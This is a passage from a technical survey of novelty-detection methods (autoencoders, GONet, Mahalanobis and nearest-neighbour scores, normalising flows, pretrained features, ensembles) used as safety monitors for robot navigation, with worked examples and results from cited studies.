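| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| (10, 9) | 9.5 | (9.5, 9.5) | 0.25 | 12.0 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | (10, 10) | 0 | 12.7 |

For any image (a, b), the error is (a − b)²/4. It depends only on the difference between the pixels, so changing the overall brightness by any amount doesn't affect it. Of the images in the table, (10, 10) is the furthest from the training data, but its error is 0.

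Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera could not produce the image (10, 10), but the same problem can occur within the valid range. If the training images came from a dim corridor and had no values above 0.1, an image of (1, 1) would be at least ten times as bright as any of them and still have a reconstruction error of zero.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove a general version, building on work from the 1980s. They begin with principal component analysis, a method that finds the d directions in which the training data vary most and describes each image by its position along them. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix V, and suppose that the data are centred on zero. Encoding an image x gives the code xV, and decoding multiplies the code by Vᵀ, the transpose of V. The proof has three steps:

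1. Choose any code c and let a = cVᵀ be the image it decodes to.
2. Encoding and decoding a gives aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix and the result is cVᵀ, which is a itself. The reconstruction error is zero.
3. Nothing limits the size of c. Starting from the outer edge of the training data and moving outwards along the learned directions, one can make a as far as desired from every training image without any rise in the error.

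The proof carries over to linear autoencoders, whose layers only multiply and add. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that a fully trained linear autoencoder learns the same directions. Its code may use different coordinates, but decoding reverses the change. Pomerleau cited this result to help explain why his method worked, reasoning that a code ideal for the training images should be poor for very different ones. This holds for images that depart from the learned directions, but a linear autoencoder can still accurately rebuild an image that merely lies much further along them.

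Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and for these Bouman and Heskes prove only that the failure can occur on particular data. Their example again uses points on the diagonal, which a small ReLU network can learn to reconstruct however far out they lie. They expect similar behaviour more widely because a ReLU network often becomes linear beyond its training data, where no more units switch on or off. The theorem by Hein and colleagues about rising confidence also relies on this property.

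Experiments with artificial two-dimensional data support this expectation. ReLU autoencoders with a one-number code reconstructed some points far outside the training data almost perfectly, in one case better than much of the training data. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off at high and low inputs, mostly avoided this. However, when the training data formed two clusters, a sigmoid network also had low error in a band between them.

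Bouman and Heskes then trained an image autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They gave it a code of only two numbers, because an autoencoder with a long code may learn to copy its input. To look for failures, they decoded points from across the space of possible codes and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the resulting pictures. One picture shared features with the training digits but didn't resemble any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on the training images was 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s gave an error of 0.022 for a blend of the two digits, against a minimum of 1.61 on its training images.

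These pictures came from a deliberate search, and the autoencoder's decoder generated them, so the experiment doesn't show how often a robot's camera would capture such an image. The failures didn't appear in every run. They depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some appeared or disappeared from one pass through the training data to the next. One region of low error contained slanted 1s, for which a low error was reasonable.

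This inconsistency is itself a problem for a safety monitor, because a designer who has only familiar images can't tell whether a particular autoencoder will fail. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching each trained autoencoder for unfamiliar images that it reconstructs well. A grid search is enough for a two-number code, but longer codes would need an optimisation program.

### Blurred scenes and plain scenes

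An autoencoder can also have a high error on familiar images. Chen and colleagues trained one on frames from a collection of more than 45,000 images recorded on real drives in Mountain View, California. Each greyscale frame had 9,600 pixels, and the network's narrowest layer had 16 units. The autoencoder returned a blur even for familiar roads, and it looked the same as the blur it returned for images from an indoor model track.

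A larger autoencoder would probably have done better on the roads. But *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for novelty detectors, warns that extra capacity can also help an autoencoder reconstruct unfamiliar scenes. The paper also warns against treating the reconstruction error as the probability that an input is abnormal.

Blur also makes small obstacles harder to detect, because the mean squared error averages over the whole image. Suppose a traffic cone covers 96 of the 9,600 pixels and the autoencoder leaves it out, so that each of those pixels is wrong by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This adds 0.0025 to the score. A slight blur that makes every pixel wrong by 0.05 adds the same amount. If the error from blur varies by more than that across familiar frames, the score will not reliably reveal the cone.

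Mean squared error also does not distinguish well between types of change. Chen and colleagues altered an image in two ways, adding random noise to one copy and brightening another. The error relative to the original was 91.7 for the noisy copy and 90.6 for the brighter one, although the noisy copy looks much more damaged. In their driving tests, a score based on mean squared error failed to separate noisy road images from clean ones. Their own method changes both the measure of similarity and the part of the image that the autoencoder sees.

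Plain images cause the reverse problem. An autoencoder that blurs loses mostly fine detail, which a blank wall lacks. Suppose it replaces each group of four pixels with their average. A patch of ordinary corridor with values (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7) becomes 0.5 everywhere, for an error of 0.065, while a patch of white wall at 0.9 is unchanged, for an error of zero. A robot could therefore get its lowest novelty score just before it hits a wall, when the wall fills its camera's view. Bouman and Heskes mention another researcher's related theory that some unfamiliar images are easy to rebuild because they produce weaker activity inside the network.

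Fog can also lower the reconstruction error. Suppose a linear autoencoder reconstructs a uniform grey image exactly, and fog mixes every pixel half and half with that grey. The difference between the image and its reconstruction then halves at every pixel, so the mean squared error falls to a quarter of its clear-weather value. Nonlinear autoencoders don't necessarily behave this way, but a designer should check before relying on one to detect fog.

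Pomerleau's correlation would not change in this example, because it ignores contrast. That is better than a falling error but still gives no warning of the fog. The correlation is undefined for a completely black image, because its formula divides by the standard deviation of the pixels, which is zero. A simple brightness check detects a blacked-out camera better than either measure.

### Attempts to repair the score

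A useful autoencoder has to reconstruct every type of familiar scene and nothing else. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this requirement geometrically, treating each type of familiar image as a line, plane or curved surface in the space of all images.

A linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct some unfamiliar scenes. Suppose a camera has three pixels, and corridors light up only the first and lobbies only the second. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) must also reconstruct (1, 1, 0), because a linear network's output for a sum of two images is the sum of its outputs for each. That image is neither a corridor nor a lobby, but its reconstruction error is zero. The autoencoder can still detect that a scene is unfamiliar if it lights up the third pixel.

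Yamaç and colleagues call this failure "join blindness" and prove that only a nonlinear autoencoder can avoid it. A code that is too small leads to what they call "meet preference", where the autoencoder may keep what all the familiar scenes have in common and lose what is specific to each. For example, it might reconstruct the floor that corridors and lobbies share but not the lobby's chairs, and wrongly flag an ordinary lobby as unfamiliar.

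Their remedy is to show the autoencoder altered versions of familiar images during training. If s is the clean image, s′ the altered one and r the image rebuilt from s′, the added penalty is

d(r, s) + max(0, α × d(s′, s) − d(r, s′))

where d measures the difference between two images and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The first term pulls the rebuilt image towards the clean one. The second pushes it away from the altered one, by a distance that grows with the size of the alteration. Training therefore discourages the autoencoder from simply reproducing whatever it receives.

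Yamaç and colleagues report better detection on standard tests and on types of image damage absent from training, but their guarantee covers only the kinds of alteration used in training. Someone still has to guess how unfamiliar scenes will differ from familiar ones, and one attraction of novelty detection was avoiding such guesses. Another proposed fix gives the autoencoder a memory of typical familiar examples to build from. According to Bouman and Heskes, this reduces the unwanted reconstructions but makes the autoencoder much worse at reconstructing images in general.

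Rausch and colleagues instead base the size of the code on the number of classes, n, that the classifier distinguishes. The code must have at least log₂ n numbers, rounded up, and at most n, so seven known digits require between three and seven. Further rules set the number of layers and make them narrow quickly towards the middle. The best design they found had a code of seven numbers, compared with 50 in the original. It cut the share of unseen digits accepted as familiar from 83% to 8%, but also flagged 8% of the familiar digits as unfamiliar.

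They then replaced the pixel error with what they call a semantic error. The classifier labels both the original image and the rebuilt one, and the monitor raises an alarm if the labels differ. For instance, the autoencoder might rebuild an unseen 3 as something like an 8, which would change the label. This version detected all 100 unseen digits and all 100 letters, but it also flagged 20% of the familiar digits.

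Rausch and colleagues argue that false alarms are less serious than missed detections. That is reasonable for a single image, but a robot that raised an alarm on a fifth of its familiar frames would spend much of its time in the fallback. The results are also preliminary. Finding no misses among 100 images is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%, and the researchers chose the best design by experimenting on the same task. They tested only digits and letters, and say that the method still needs testing on real traffic images. Their rule for the size of the code can't be applied directly to a steering network, which has no classes to count.

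An autoencoder can also reconstruct a model's internal features instead of pixels. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) does this and uses the mean squared error of the reconstruction in a planning loop. This should reduce the influence of irrelevant visual detail, but it has the same blind spots as other feature-based scores.

### GONet as an emergency stop

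*GONet* (Hirose, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2018) judges whether a robot can safely drive into the space in front of it. It restricts which images the decoder can produce and adds a small number of examples of dangerous scenes. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. As both improve, the generator learns to produce images that look like the training set.

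The researchers trained this pair only on images of places where the robot could drive. To collect them, they drove a small wheeled robot with a fisheye camera around buildings at Stanford University. A program automatically labelled an image as safe if the robot had kept moving at 0.3 metres a second or more throughout the 2.4 seconds centred on it. This produced 35,783 safe images from 7.2 hours of recordings. People also took a small set of unsafe images by carefully positioning the robot near stairs and obstacles.

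For each new image, another network finds a code of 100 numbers from which the generator can draw the most similar picture. An earlier method searched for the code step by step and took about eight seconds per image, while GONet processes about 90 images a second. The generator has learned to draw only safe places, so it often blurs out obstacles and tends to turn closed passages into open ones. Differences between the real and generated pictures are therefore a sign of danger.

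GONet's last stage combines three inputs: the pixel differences between the two pictures, the differences between the discriminator's feature vectors for them, and the feature vector of the real image. The researchers trained this stage on 400 safe and 400 unsafe images. They tested it on 800 others, half of them unsafe, from buildings outside the training set. They also compared it with simpler versions and with an autoencoder modelled on Richter and Roy's.

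| Basis of the decision | Trained with unsafe images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, pixel error | No | 64.25% |
| GONet's generator, reconstruction error | No | 72.5% |
| GONet's generator, pixel differences | Yes | 85.38% |
| Feature vector of the real image | Yes | 92.25% |
| All three of GONet's measures | Yes | 94.25% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the autoencoder's 64.25% accuracy is poor, even though the researchers used a separate set of safe and unsafe images to choose its threshold. The comparison is a little unfair, because the autoencoder is designed to detect unfamiliar images and the test measured how well it detected dangerous ones.

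The lower rows suggest that the unsafe examples mattered more than the reconstruction. The real image's feature vector alone gave 92.25% accuracy, and adding both comparisons with the reconstruction corrected a net 16 of the 800 decisions. The generator still helped indirectly, because the discriminator learned its features by training against it.

For the emergency stop, Hirose and colleagues used GONet+T, a version that also uses earlier frames. A person drove the robot by remote control while GONet+T checked three images a second and overrode the person's commands when it classified the way ahead as unsafe. On a second, larger collection, GONet+T correctly classified 94.45% of the test images, and a version with two cameras reached 96.9%.

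During demonstrations in unfamiliar buildings, GONet stopped the robot before stairs, glass walls, fences, doors and people. It also reacted when someone suddenly threw objects, including a jacket and a binder, in front of the robot. In a separate mapping demonstration, it marked stairs and parts of a fence that a laser range sensor had missed. A pure novelty detector could easily miss the glass walls, but GONet had also learned from labelled examples of danger.

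These were demonstrations, with no count of successes and failures, but they exposed some weaknesses. The robot stopped for a tangled wire on the floor only after part of the wire was underneath it. GONet+T also missed a few very small objects, such as a computer mouse close in colour to the carpet, and the robot pushed them along the floor. In separate tests on recorded video, strong shadows sometimes made GONet+T judge a clear path unsafe.

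## Scoring a scene by its probability or its distance from the training images

An autoencoder can accurately rebuild an image even when its code is far from the code of every training image. To catch such cases, *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) adds the new code's distance from the training codes to the novelty score. Other methods skip reconstruction and score an image by its distance from the training images, or by its probability under a statistical model of them. Both scores usually work better on feature vectors than on pixels.

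### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats all features alike, but some features vary more than others, and some rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. For a feature vector v, it is

D(v) = √[(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)]

where μ is the average training vector. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies across the training images and how closely each pair of features moves together.

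Suppose there are only two features, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. In the training images, it is fairly common for both features to be high, as at (2, 2), but one is almost never high while the other is low, as at (2, −2).

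The 2018 paper tested its combined score on handwritten digits. Each autoencoder learned one digit, and the other nine counted as unfamiliar. The score was the Mahalanobis distance of the code plus the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on held-out familiar images. For an autoencoder trained on 2s with a code of 32 numbers, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. It didn't help with 1s, where reconstruction error alone was already nearly perfect, and it often made detection worse with codes of 512 numbers or more.

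Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the familiar images form a single cluster. If half of a robot's training images have a feature value near −3 and the other half have a value near 3, the mean is 0. An image with a value of 0 resembles neither half, but its distance is 0.

### Nearest neighbours and random networks

A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem. The robot stores the feature vectors of its training images and measures the distance from a new image's vector to the closest stored one. In the example with two groups, the image at 0 would score about 3.

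*Do You Know the Way?* (2025) uses this score on a mobile robot that learns which ground it can cross. DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on a huge collection of images, turns each camera image into a vector of 384 numbers. The robot finds the closest stored vector, and if the distance reaches a threshold, it asks a person to label the image. The threshold comes from the distances between the stored vectors and their nearest neighbours, so setting it requires no unfamiliar examples.

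The drawback is that the search takes longer as the store grows. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a score that takes less computation, based on how much a new image would add to the diversity of the training vectors. It worked about as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it. They also point out that Mahalanobis scores require a lot of computation when a classifier has many classes, since the work grows with the number of classes times the square of the number of features. This matters less for a steering network, which has no classes, and a single covariance matrix for 2,048 features takes only about four million multiplications per image. Their own score weights each class by the classifier's output probabilities, so it would need changes to monitor a steering network.

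Random network distillation computes a novelty score using two networks and no stored images. The first network has random weights and is never trained. The second learns to predict the first one's output on familiar images, and the novelty score is the squared difference between the two outputs. The second network wasn't trained on unfamiliar images, so its predictions for them should be poor.

This method can have the same blind spot as an autoencoder. In the two-pixel camera example, every training image (a, b) has a equal to b. Suppose the random network outputs 3a − b. This equals 2a on the training images, so the second network could learn a + b and match it exactly. For the image (1, 0), the outputs are 3 and 1, and their squared difference gives a score of 4. For (10, 10), both outputs are 20 and the score is zero, although the image is far from the training data. Practical networks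 aren't linear, which makes such agreement less likely, but training doesn't rule it out.

### Normalising flows

A density score comes from a model that assigns a probability density to every possible vector. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it can be greater than 1. The novelty score is normally the negative logarithm of the density, so vectors with lower density get higher scores.

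The simplest probability model is a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Its negative log density is D²/2 plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so the two scores rank images identically. A Gaussian mixture adds several bell curves together and can represent separate groups of images. A normalising flow can learn more complicated distributions.

The flow is a reversible function f that converts a vector x into another vector z of the same length. Training adjusts f until the converted training vectors follow a standard bell curve, whose density is easy to calculate. However, f also stretches and squeezes space. If it stretches a region to twice its original volume, the same images are spread half as densely. The change-of-variables formula corrects for this:

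log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

Here p_Z is the density of the standard bell curve, and the determinant measures how much f expands the volume around x.

Determinants of large matrices are slow to compute, so many flows use coupling layers, which keep the calculation simple:

1. Split the vector into two halves, u and w.
2. Feed u into a small neural network, which outputs a scale s and a shift t for each number in w.
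3. Keep u as it is and replace w with w × exp(s) + t.
4. In the next layer, swap the roles of the two halves.

A computer can undo a layer because u is unchanged. It feeds u into the same small network, gets the same s and t, and reverses step 3. The logarithm of the volume change is the sum of all the s values.

One coupling layer is enough for the two correlated features above. It keeps a and replaces b with (b − 0.9a)/√0.19, which corresponds to s = 0.83 and t = −2.06a. The point (2, 2) becomes (2, 0.46), and (2, −2) becomes (2, −8.72). Their squared distances from the centre, 4.2 and 80, equal the squared Mahalanobis distances of the original points. Halving these and adding the constants gives novelty scores of 3.1 and 41.0. A flow with many layers can do the same for curved or lumpy clouds of training vectors.

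### When unfamiliar images get a higher density

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar images get a low density. They trained flows on the pixels of small images and measured the average negative log density in bits per pixel value. A lower figure means that the flow assigns the images a higher density.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per pixel value |
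|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | New photographs of the same kinds | 3.46 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Pictures of clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.96 |
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images scored as more probable. The object photographs have 3,072 pixel values each, so a gap of 1.08 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The flow therefore typically assigned a house number about 2^3300 times the density of a photograph like those it had trained on. Images of a single constant colour scored as even more probable, at 0.59 bits per value. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher densities to the unfamiliar images, and averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher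 densities to the object photographs.

A blank wall is close to an image of one constant colour, so it could get a very low novelty score, as it can with reconstruction error.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by comparing how much the images vary. For two collections with the same average image, the difference in average log density is roughly

½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)]

where Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the unfamiliar and familiar pixels, H describes the curvature of the log density at the average image, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. For a simplified type of flow, they show that the curvature is always downward, as at the top of a hill, so the less varied collection gets the higher density. House numbers have about the same average as the object photographs but vary less. In the words of the paper, they sit "inside of" the training set. As this account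 predicts, blending images towards grey raised their density. Fog has the same effect, so it could lower this novelty score as well as the reconstruction error.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out that the most probable single image need not be typical. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all random draws from it are about 55 units away. An image near the centre would have an extremely high density and still look like none of the draws. Their test therefore also treats unusually high densities as suspicious.

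Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that this test can't detect unfamiliar images whose densities happen to match those of familiar ones. The test also classifies a batch of images at a time, on the assumption that the images are all familiar or all unfamiliar. They consider this assumption unrealistic for most uses. It is more reasonable for a robot, since consecutive frames usually show the same place, but waiting for a batch delays the alarm.

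Kirichenko and colleagues base their own explanation on how the coupling layers work. When a flow works on pixels, each layer uses some of the pixels to predict the rest, and the density is high when the predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow trained on clothing can predict the pixels of a handwritten digit very well. The flows could tell two collections apart when the researchers explicitly trained them to, but ordinary training did little to reward this. Detection improved when the researchers limited the capacity of the small networks inside the coupling layers.

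These explanations are compatible, since plain images both vary less and are easier to predict. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) finds the same bias toward plain images in many kinds of deep model. Even among familiar test images, those with smooth backgrounds and little fine detail get the highest densities, and this ordering persists in models trained on a single image.

Researchers have proposed many fixes, including taking the ratio of two models' densities and correcting for the complexity of the image (*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each image before the flow scores it, more strongly when the image is less similar to a store of familiar ones. Familiar images then get higher densities than unfamiliar ones. But this still happens when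 the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that the separation comes mostly from the comparison with the stored images, a comparison that a nearest-neighbour score makes directly.

A simpler solution is to train the flow on high-level features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detect unfamiliar images better this way. The features describe the content of an image and leave out much of the pixel detail that otherwise dominates the density. Feature vectors are also much shorter than images, so a flow needs less data to learn their distribution. However, the flow can't detect differences that the features don't record.

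### Footholds as the only labels

Novelty detection for outdoor robots is older than these methods. In *Online Learning Techniques for Improving Robot Navigation in Unfamiliar Domains*, Sofman (2010) developed algorithms that learn while a robot operates and tested them on large mobile robots. Sofman started from the premise that robots trained in representative areas still run into situations outside their experience.

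*Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, by Lorenz Wellhausen, René Ranftl and Marco Hutter, is one of the most thorough comparisons of novelty scores on robot data. The detectors trained only on image patches of ground where ANYmal, a four-legged robot, had stepped safely. Software worked out the camera's path and marked each foothold in every image that showed it, including those taken before the robot reached it. About 2.5 hours of walking through a park, a forest and farmland produced 10,000 training patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

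The test data came from a training site for search-and-rescue teams, where the researchers could safely light a fire. The robot walked much the same route in sun, in rain, on wet ground, at twilight and past the fire. For each walk, the team labelled 500 dangerous patches of ground by hand and used them only for testing.

The researchers compared three kinds of score. The first was an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The second was Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map all safe patches close to one fixed point and scores a new patch by its distance from that point. The third came from a normalising flow on feature vectors from a small image network. They tested each score on different combinations of colour, depth and surface normals (the directions surfaces face). Some versions also used the robot's tilt to separate height from horizontal distance in the depth data. The table gives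 the AUROC in sunny conditions. The Deep SVDD column shows the best of four variants for each input, and the flow column shows a version whose feature network came from an autoencoder and stayed fixed while the flow trained.

| Input | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | Flow on fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Depth | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Colour and depth | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
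| Colour and normals | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Colour, tilt-corrected depth and normals | 0.945 | 0.62 | 0.951 |

The flow had the highest score, but the surface normals mattered more than the choice of method. With the best input, the flow's lead over the autoencoder was smaller than the variation in the flow's score between training runs. Every method did poorly with colour alone. Wellhausen and colleagues explain that concrete walls and asphalt streets have very similar textures, so a colour image may not show which of them the robot can walk on.

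Despite an AUROC of 0.95, the flow on colour and depth raised many false alarms at a usable threshold. With the full training set, it rejected 57% of the safe patches when its threshold was set to detect 95% of the dangerous ones.

The team started again with 500 patches and added more from the new site in batches of 500. Detection improved in every condition, most of all in rain. Patches from rain and twilight reduced false alarms at that 95% detection rate more than sunny ones did, even on sunny test images. The flow also reliably flagged fire and smoke, which were not in the training data. It flagged tall plants and shiny reflections for the same reason, though at least some of the plants were probably harmless.

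The training curves support the same conclusion as the work of Nalisnick and colleagues. When the feature network could change during training, some flows assigned a higher density to the training patches but separated safe from dangerous ground less well. A designer who has only safe patches can't detect this loss of separation.

The flow took 43 milliseconds per image on the robot's type of computer, compared with 9 for the autoencoder and 5 for Deep SVDD. The flow can therefore process about 23 images a second, which is fast enough for a walking robot. All the accuracy figures come from recorded data, so they don't show how well the robot would have navigated with the detector in control.

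### Wild Visual Navigation

A later system by some researchers from the same laboratory uses novelty to train another network. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (2023) describes how the robot ANYmal learns to recognise passable ground within minutes of arriving somewhere new. A person steers the robot briefly, and the system labels the ground it crosses by how closely the robot kept to the commanded speed, from 0 for impassable to 1 for easy.

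Ground that the robot has not crossed is harder to label. It might be a tree, or it might be more of the same grass. To tell these apart, the system divides each image into about 100 segments and describes each one with features from DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the features of the segments that the robot walked on. A formula converts its reconstruction error into a confidence c between 0 and 1 that a segment resembles crossed ground. The main network then learns by minimising

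Σ_crossed (predicted − measured)² + Σ_other (1 − c) × predicted²

For a tree, c is near 0, so the second term pushes the prediction towards "impassable". For untouched grass that looks like grass the robot has crossed, c is near 1 and the term has almost no effect, so the network can give both patches the same rating.

On hand-labelled test images from a grassland site, a network that treated all uncrossed ground as impassable classified 64% of pixels correctly. The novelty score alone and the full system both reached 78%. Models didn't transfer well between sites, even on the same day and within a few kilometres. A model trained in the grassland scored 73% in a forest, where one trained on site scored 82%.

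In field tests, two minutes of steering were enough for the robot to reach all eight goals among trees. It also followed a park footpath in three runs of 0.5 to 1.4 kilometres, with some help at intersections. In one run the researchers loosened the settings, and the robot mistook muddy patches for the path until a person corrected it. Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, added more cameras and took the robot from a laboratory to the outdoors under manual control. The system correctly marked windows and closed glass doors as impassable, while the map built from its depth sensors showed them as open. A glass door is difficult for a detector that scores whole images, but this system judged each part of the image against ground that the robot had crossed.

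### Road scenes and pretrained vision models

In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (2022), Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues trained a feature network for road vehicles without labels. The network had to tell every training image from all the others, as if each were its own class. This gave each image a unit vector v of 128 numbers. They fitted a density proportional to exp(κμᵀv) to the training vectors, where μ is their average direction and κ measures how tightly they cluster around it. With κ fixed, the score depends only on the angle between a new image's vector and μ.

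The network and a comparison autoencoder were both trained on clear daytime scenes from American cities. The feature-based score had the higher AUROC in every condition: 0.76 against 0.61 for rain, 0.69 against 0.64 for dusk and dawn, and 0.80 against 0.78 for night. These figures are modest partly because the labels are unreliable. Some images labelled rainy look clear, and some labelled clear look rainy.

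Ranjbar and colleagues also compared the score with the errors of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as a category such as road, car or building. The segmentation errors generally rose with novelty, though with considerable scatter. Both networks had trained only on daytime images, and the test mixed day and night, so the change from day to night may explain much of the pattern, as with the change of road in Pomerleau's test.

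More recent work often uses features from a large pretrained model. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared four families of these models, combined with five ways of scoring their features. The familiar images were ordinary street scenes from a standard collection. The table shows the AUROC for the best combination and two alternatives.

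| Score | Real objects on the road | Artificially inserted objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, features from the segmentation network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Flow, features from a network trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Flow, features from Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects from written descriptions, is clearly the best at detecting unexpected objects and fog, but a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet is nearly as good for rain. The top row shows that a network trained for one driving task may retain little information about anything else. The best figures probably overstate performance somewhat, since Keser and colleagues picked the combination that produced them from dozens after seeing the results. That combination also did worse on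 real rain that left no drops on the lens, missing about a third of those images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

The best pretrained model depends on the test. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour score beat the other pretrained models by a wide margin on general image tests. In the driving tests, the largest DINOv2 model missed 54% of the images with heavy artificial fog at a false alarm rate of 5%, even with a flow, while Grounding DINO with a flow missed none. A plausible reason is that DINOv2 learned to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture, which helps it recognise objects but makes it harder to detect changes in weather.

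Features increasingly come from pretrained models, but a designer still has to fit a detector to the robot's own familiar images. Sometimes this only means storing vectors, as in *Do You Know the Way?*. In other cases the detector needs training. With Grounding DINO, the AUROC for inserted objects rose from 0.60 with a simple average-similarity score to 0.99 with a trained flow. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* and Wild Visual Navigation also train autoencoders on pretrained features. The computation is manageable, since the DINO model in Wild Visual Navigation took 17 milliseconds per image on the robot's computer.

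Keser and colleagues also tested whether their density score could identify images on which a driving network does badly. They took segmentation networks trained on German streets, ran them on scenes from India, and discarded the images with the lowest densities. Keeping only the most familiar quarter raised one network's result from 43.6 to 49.4 on a 100-point measure of how well its labelled regions matched the true ones. The density score carries some information about errors, but a gain of about six points is small for discarding three quarters of the images.

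## Scoring only what matters to the navigation task

Comparing whole images gives a high novelty score to any large change in scenery, but only some changes affect where a robot should go. Ideally, a monitor would score only this task-relevant novelty. One approach is to measure the uncertainty of the navigation network's prediction instead of comparing images.

### Disagreement as a score

Model uncertainty is high when settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well disagree about a new image. A Bayesian prediction takes this into account by averaging over the weights:

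p(y | x, A) = ∫ p(y | x, A, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the image, A is the planned sequence of actions, y is the outcome (such as a collision), and w is one setting of the weights. The term p(w | D) is how plausible that setting is, given the training data D. The integral is far too large to compute exactly, so programs use a sample of weights. There are several ways to get one:

- An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. In the bootstrap version, each trains on its own random resample of the data, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all.
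- Dropout sampling uses a single network and randomly switches off some of its units on each pass. Repeated passes over the same image then give different predictions.
- A network with Bayesian weights stores an average and a spread for each weight and draws new values on every pass.

The spread of the predictions can serve as a novelty score, or it can go straight into the planner. Kahn and colleagues, who combined an ensemble with dropout, did the latter. Their cautious estimate of the collision probability is

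P = L(mean(f) + λ × sd(f))

where f is a network's output before the logistic function L, sd is the standard deviation across the sampled networks, and λ sets how cautious the robot is.

Suppose five networks give outputs of −3.2, −3.1, −3.0, −2.9 and −2.8 in a familiar corridor. The mean is −3, which corresponds to a collision probability of 5%. With λ = 2, the cautious estimate is 6%. In an unfamiliar room, the outputs might be −6, −5, −3, −1 and 0. The mean is still −3, but the cautious estimate is 83%. The planner multiplies this estimate by the square of the speed, so the robot would have to slow to about a quarter of its speed to keep the penalty the same as in the corridor. The planner therefore needs no threshold or separate fallback.

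The formula uses the spread of the outputs before they pass through the logistic function, because that function shrinks differences near 0 and 1. Outputs of −14, −10 and −6 differ widely, but all three correspond to probabilities below 0.3%.

The main drawback is the computation required. Ten networks take about ten times as much work to train and run as one, while ten dropout passes multiply only the work of running the network. Planning adds to this because each possible course of action requires its own estimate, and the drone's planner compared 190 at each step. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on the real robots, so that the robots could react in time. Each network had just two layers of 40 units, and the drone's camera image was only 16 pixels square. The researchers acknowledge that a small ensemble often gives inaccurate uncertainty estimates and that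 dropout, which takes less computation, tends to underestimate uncertainty.

### Whether the disagreement means anything

A penalty for uncertainty could make a robot safer just by slowing it down everywhere. To check this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread with a constant in a simulation of a drone learning to fly past a cylinder. Small constants made training no safer and reduced performance. A large constant made training much safer but left the drone far short of its target speed. The real spread gave a better trade-off, so it must have carried some information about the drone's surroundings.

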